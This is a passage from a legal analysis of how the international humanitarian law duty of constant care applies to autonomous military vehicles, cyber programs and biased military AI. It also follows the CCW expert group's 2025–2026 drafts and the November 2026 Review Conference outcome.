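Jensen (2020), an American law professor, comes closer in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He quotes the essay with approval on supply vehicles and then turns to attacks. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, and that machines may one day perform it better. He thinks the legal standard should be the "best application possible", not the best humanly possible. Taken literally, that standard could oblige an army to use a machine that outperformed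 its officers. But Jensen is proposing what the standard should be, and he claims only that existing law does not require human judgement in targeting.

The ICRC disagrees with Jensen about existing law. It holds that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and cannot delegate this to a machine, although machines may perform technical tasks. It relies partly on the wording of Article 57(2), which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen replies that the phrase covers commanders who send autonomous weapons into battle, and that it does not clearly require human judgement about each target.

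An autonomous weapon may strike too fast for its user to intervene, or make it impossible to warn civilians. If another weapon would allow these precautions and so reduce the harm, the ICRC also says the law may require an attacker to use it, even if it is not autonomous. This is compatible with the essay's suggestion, because both compare the harm that the available options would do to civilians. For example, an army might have to let a truck drive itself but keep a person in charge of a missile.

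Human judgement need not mean live supervision. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon by limiting its targets and area of operation before launch, even if they cannot intervene afterwards. He compares such a weapon to a thermostat, which adjusts the heating by itself but according to its owner's decision. The ICRC also wants strict limits set in advance, but would add supervision and a way to switch the weapon off wherever feasible.

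Even if Jensen's standard became law, it would probably not override a ban. The duty to choose the least harmful weapon applies only to weapons that an attacker may lawfully use. Markham and Schmitt note that some weapons, such as poison and blinding lasers, remain forbidden even when they could hit a military target precisely and without risk to civilians. A protocol could forbid some autonomous weapons in the same way. If those weapons later proved to harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, the ban might lead to more civilian deaths, but a state could still obey both treaties.

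## How the argument fared from 2019 to November 2026

Most of Jensen's 2020 paper concerns weapons that choose their own targets, but a short section discusses Article 57(1) and machines that do not fight. There he quotes Jenks and Liivoja on driverless vehicles and on drones that lose their radio link. He agrees with them that the paragraph covers military operations generally, even though Article 57 is titled "Precautions in attack". Since an unarmed machine can still kill or injure people, he concludes that commanders must use it with constant care for civilians.

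He adopts only part of the essay. He does not discuss its suggestion that states might have to use autonomous vehicles once these become safer, although his own "best application possible" standard would support it. He also does not say how close to the fighting an activity must be for the rule to cover it. He calls logistics a "non-combat" operation but cites the *Commentary*'s definition, which requires "a view to combat". These are consistent if he means only that the vehicle itself does not fight, but it would still be unclear which supply journeys the rule covers.

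### Autonomous cyber operations

Jenks and Liivoja said in passing that the duty of constant care applies to hostile cyber operations too mild to count as attacks. Jensen extends the point to cyber systems that act autonomously. Suppose an army releases a program that spreads through an enemy's military network, copies documents and selects which computers to enter next without human input. Because the program destroys nothing, using it is probably not an attack. If it spreads into a hospital's network and slows the computers there, the detailed precautions in Article 57(2) may not apply, but on Jensen's reading the duty of constant care does.

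Jensen quotes the *Tallinn Manual* experts' view that the duty of constant care continues throughout an operation. This is hard to apply if the program works out of contact with its makers. The makers can limit which networks it may enter and set a date for it to delete itself, much as a drone's designers decide in advance what it does when the link drops. But if the experts are right, these preparations may not be enough, and the army may need a way to monitor the program and stop it.

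Jensen writes that operators must ensure the autonomous system "can exercise constant care". Taken literally, this gives the machine a duty that belongs to the people and the state using it. It would be safer to say that the machine must be able to do what care requires, such as stopping when it leaves the intended network. Article 57(1) requires care without specifying who must take it, so it suits Jensen's view of human judgement better than Article 57(2) does.

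Jensen's agreement is only partly independent support. He wrote the article for a project of the cyber centre in Tallinn, Liivoja co-edited the resulting book, and Jensen had belonged to the expert group whose rule he cites.

Jensen also quotes a 2019 statement to the GGE in which the United Kingdom argued that attention to a weapon's critical functions alone would probably not ensure human control, which depended on many safeguards across the weapon's development and use. The United Kingdom was thus questioning the talks' narrow focus within months of the essay. Its statement concerned control over weapons, however, and does not endorse a duty of care for supply trucks.

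### Vehicles that escape legal review

A duty of care protects civilians better if someone checks a machine before an army uses it. Liivoja and Netta Goussac, a co-author of SIPRI's 2023 report on compliance, examined such checks in two articles. Neither article mentions the 2018 essay, but both concern a problem it left open.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja note that armed forces use AI in logistics, maintenance and surveillance as well as in targeting. An autonomous weapon clearly needs a legal review under Article 36 of AP I, but a vehicle built for surveillance rather than to inflict harm may not. A state that reads Article 36 narrowly could field such a vehicle without a review. The article's terms probably fit an unarmed supply truck even less well, because surveillance often helps an army choose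 targets and carrying supplies does not.

Goussac and Liivoja prefer a functional approach, which they credit to the legal scholar Damian Copeland. Reviewers would list what a machine does, ask whether international law regulates each function, and check that the machine can comply. Jenks and Liivoja think about autonomy in a similar way in their essay. For a supply truck, the review would cover the truck's driving and, on the wide reading of Article 57(1), test it against the duty of constant care. Goussac and Liivoja recommended the functional approach in 2025 mainly because a narrower one would make reviews less useful.

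Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, offer a firmer legal basis. Under Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, states undertake to respect the law and to ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja argue that this includes a duty of due diligence, and that a state fielding military AI without checking whether it can comply with IHL has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Common Article 1 also binds the United States and Israel, which are not parties to AP I and review weapons under national policy. It covers more than weapons and continues to apply after first use.

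If they are right, a state would have to assess a driverless truck before sending it to war, which would support the essay's demand for careful design better than Article 57(1) does. However, common Article 1 would only require the assessment, and reviewers would still need a rule to apply. For the United States, constant care is such a rule only if it is customary law.

States that have joined AP I face a different problem, because Article 36 requires them to determine whether the use of a weapon would be prohibited in some or all circumstances, while constant care is a duty to act. Almost any truck can be used lawfully somewhere, such as on an empty desert road. The reader who commented on the ICRC blog essay had already wondered how states would handle constant care in a legal review.

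In their 2026 article, Goussac and Liivoja want reviewers to identify the conditions under which a machine can be used lawfully, instead of simply approving or rejecting it. A reviewer might clear a self-driving truck for open roads, exclude it from crowded towns and require a human driver where the enemy is jamming satellite signals.

Such conditions could soon go out of date, because a supplier may update the software several times a year. Someone must then decide which updates need a fresh review. Reviewers may also struggle to get evidence, because the manufacturer often holds the test results and may have commercial reasons not to share them.

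Goussac and Liivoja conclude that legal reviews are essential but insufficient, because a state conducting one applies the law without settling what the standard should be. This is a serious limit for constant care, since two states could review the same truck, accept very different risks to pedestrians and both believe they had complied.

### Bias and the people a machine fails to see

Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, who co-wrote SIPRI's 2023 report, apply constant care to biased military AI in *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025). By bias they mean that a system systematically and unfairly favors or disfavors certain groups, often because its training data represent some people poorly. They do not mention Jenks and Liivoja's essay. They treat constant care as part of the principle of precautions in attack, so their argument does not depend on the wide reading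 of Article 57(1).

They describe two ways bias can harm civilians. A system may mistake civilians for threats. It might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign that someone belongs to the enemy in a place where migrant workers commonly use them, or mistake armed men at a hunt or a festival for fighters. It may also overlook civilians. If its training data contain few wheelchair users, a system that estimates how many civilians are near a target may not count people in wheelchairs, and the commander will underestimate the harm.

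Bruun and Bo think developers should collect data that represent the place where an army will use the system, and should employ varied teams to collect and label them. They acknowledge that gathering more data about local people may mean more surveillance of them. If a system only recommends targets, users need several layers of checks before acting. If it attacks by itself, users must restrict it beforehand to situations where bias is unlikely to matter, such as clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians.

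They say that constant care "arguably" requires a party to consider the diversity of the whole civilian population, and that states and experts have yet to work out the specific requirements. The case for this duty is persuasive, because care that reliably protects only some civilians falls short of care for "the civilian population". It is much less clear how much unequal risk the law would tolerate.

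The danger of overlooking people also applies to driving, which Bruun and Bo do not discuss, and it complicates the essay's suggestion that states might have to use the safer vehicle. In a hypothetical example, trucks meet 10,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom use wheelchairs. Remote drivers fail to notice 2 in every 1,000 pedestrians, whether or not they use wheelchairs. The autonomous system fails to notice 1 in 20 wheelchair users but only 1 in 1,000 other pedestrians.

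| Who drives | Wheelchair users missed | Others missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driver | 0.2 | 19.8 | 20 |
| Autonomous system | 5 | 9.9 | 14.9 |

The autonomous system misses about a quarter fewer people overall, but it is 25 times as likely to miss someone in a wheelchair. An army that looked only at the total would choose it without noticing the problem. Constant care would at least require the army to look for such differences and try to correct them. It is less clear whether the army could use the trucks in the meantime. It might keep them off streets near a hospital and use them elsewhere.

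### What the GGE's draft covered

The treaty talks remained focused on weapons. As late as 2025 the GGE's chair was circulating papers on "the critical functions of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems), according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December that the group carried into its final year, described these systems as combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. The draft added "identify" to the older formula, but all three tasks concern targeting.

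The draft referred several times to distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, but never to constant care. So it did not cover navigation, as Jenks and Liivoja had advised, but it also did not address their worry that a protocol might restrict something constant care required.

The draft gave some grounds for that worry. Once a machine qualified as an autonomous weapon, some of the proposed measures would affect the whole machine. States were to keep it within a defined perimeter and ensure that it could not significantly change its own "mission parameters" without human intervention. The draft did not define "mission parameters", so the term could include a route.

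According to the UN transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on 4 September 2026 that the group's characterisation of autonomous weapons depended on what a system could do, whatever its purpose or primary function. A supply truck with a gun that can find and shoot down drones by itself would therefore probably count as an autonomous weapon, even though its main job is carrying supplies.

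Suppose displaced families block the truck's planned road while the enemy is jamming its radio. Constant care may require the truck to stop or take another road. If stopping would endanger people nearby because the truck might be attacked, a detour is better. But if the route is a mission parameter, changing it might require a human's permission, which the truck cannot get.

Turkey addressed almost this point at the same session. It said it understood paragraph 36(d) of the text not to rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. On that reading, the army could approve several roads before the journey and let the truck choose among them. The solution is sensible, but Turkey's statement does not bind other states.

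Turkey also insisted that "must" in the text referred only to each state's existing obligations, and noted that it was not a party to AP I. Other governments likewise stressed how little the text would change the law. When in den Bosch introduced a revised draft on 3 September, he said he had deleted a paragraph because some states thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while others feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. According to the UN's transcript of that day's meeting, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Austria said the deleted paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. France reminded the group that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

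The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. It recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The transcript of the preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that governments still disagreed widely soon afterwards. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental late changes, and called for negotiations on a protocol.

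The broader questions about military AI were meanwhile moving to other forums. In *Remarks by Ambassador Kmentt at the ASEAN Regional Forum Inter-Sessional Meeting*, Kmentt (2026), Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said that no single forum could deal with all of them, and that Austria was therefore also working through the UN General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. A discussion of driverless supply vehicles would fit more easily in such forums than in talks about particular weapons.

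### The November 2026 decision

Midway through the Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, and its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the failure to American and Russian opposition.

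The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate. States are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may create no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The work will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In 2018 Jenks and Liivoja had called the group's task "massive and potentially interminable".

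The conflict Jenks and Liivoja feared has not yet arisen, because there is no protocol on autonomous weapons that could conflict with AP I. If the new instrument is non-binding, it cannot release a party to AP I from the duty of constant care. A government might still feel political pressure to follow a restriction that made its vehicles less safe, but it could not use it as a legal excuse.

A binding protocol would raise the problem more directly, though Article 2 of the CCW is a partial safeguard. It provides that nothing in the convention or its protocols detracts from a state's other obligations under IHL, so a protocol could not cancel the constant care duty. But the army with the blocked supply truck would still have to work out how to obey both rules. Negotiators could avoid the problem by stating that limits on changing mission parameters do not prevent a vehicle from choosing a safer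 route within an area that a person has approved.
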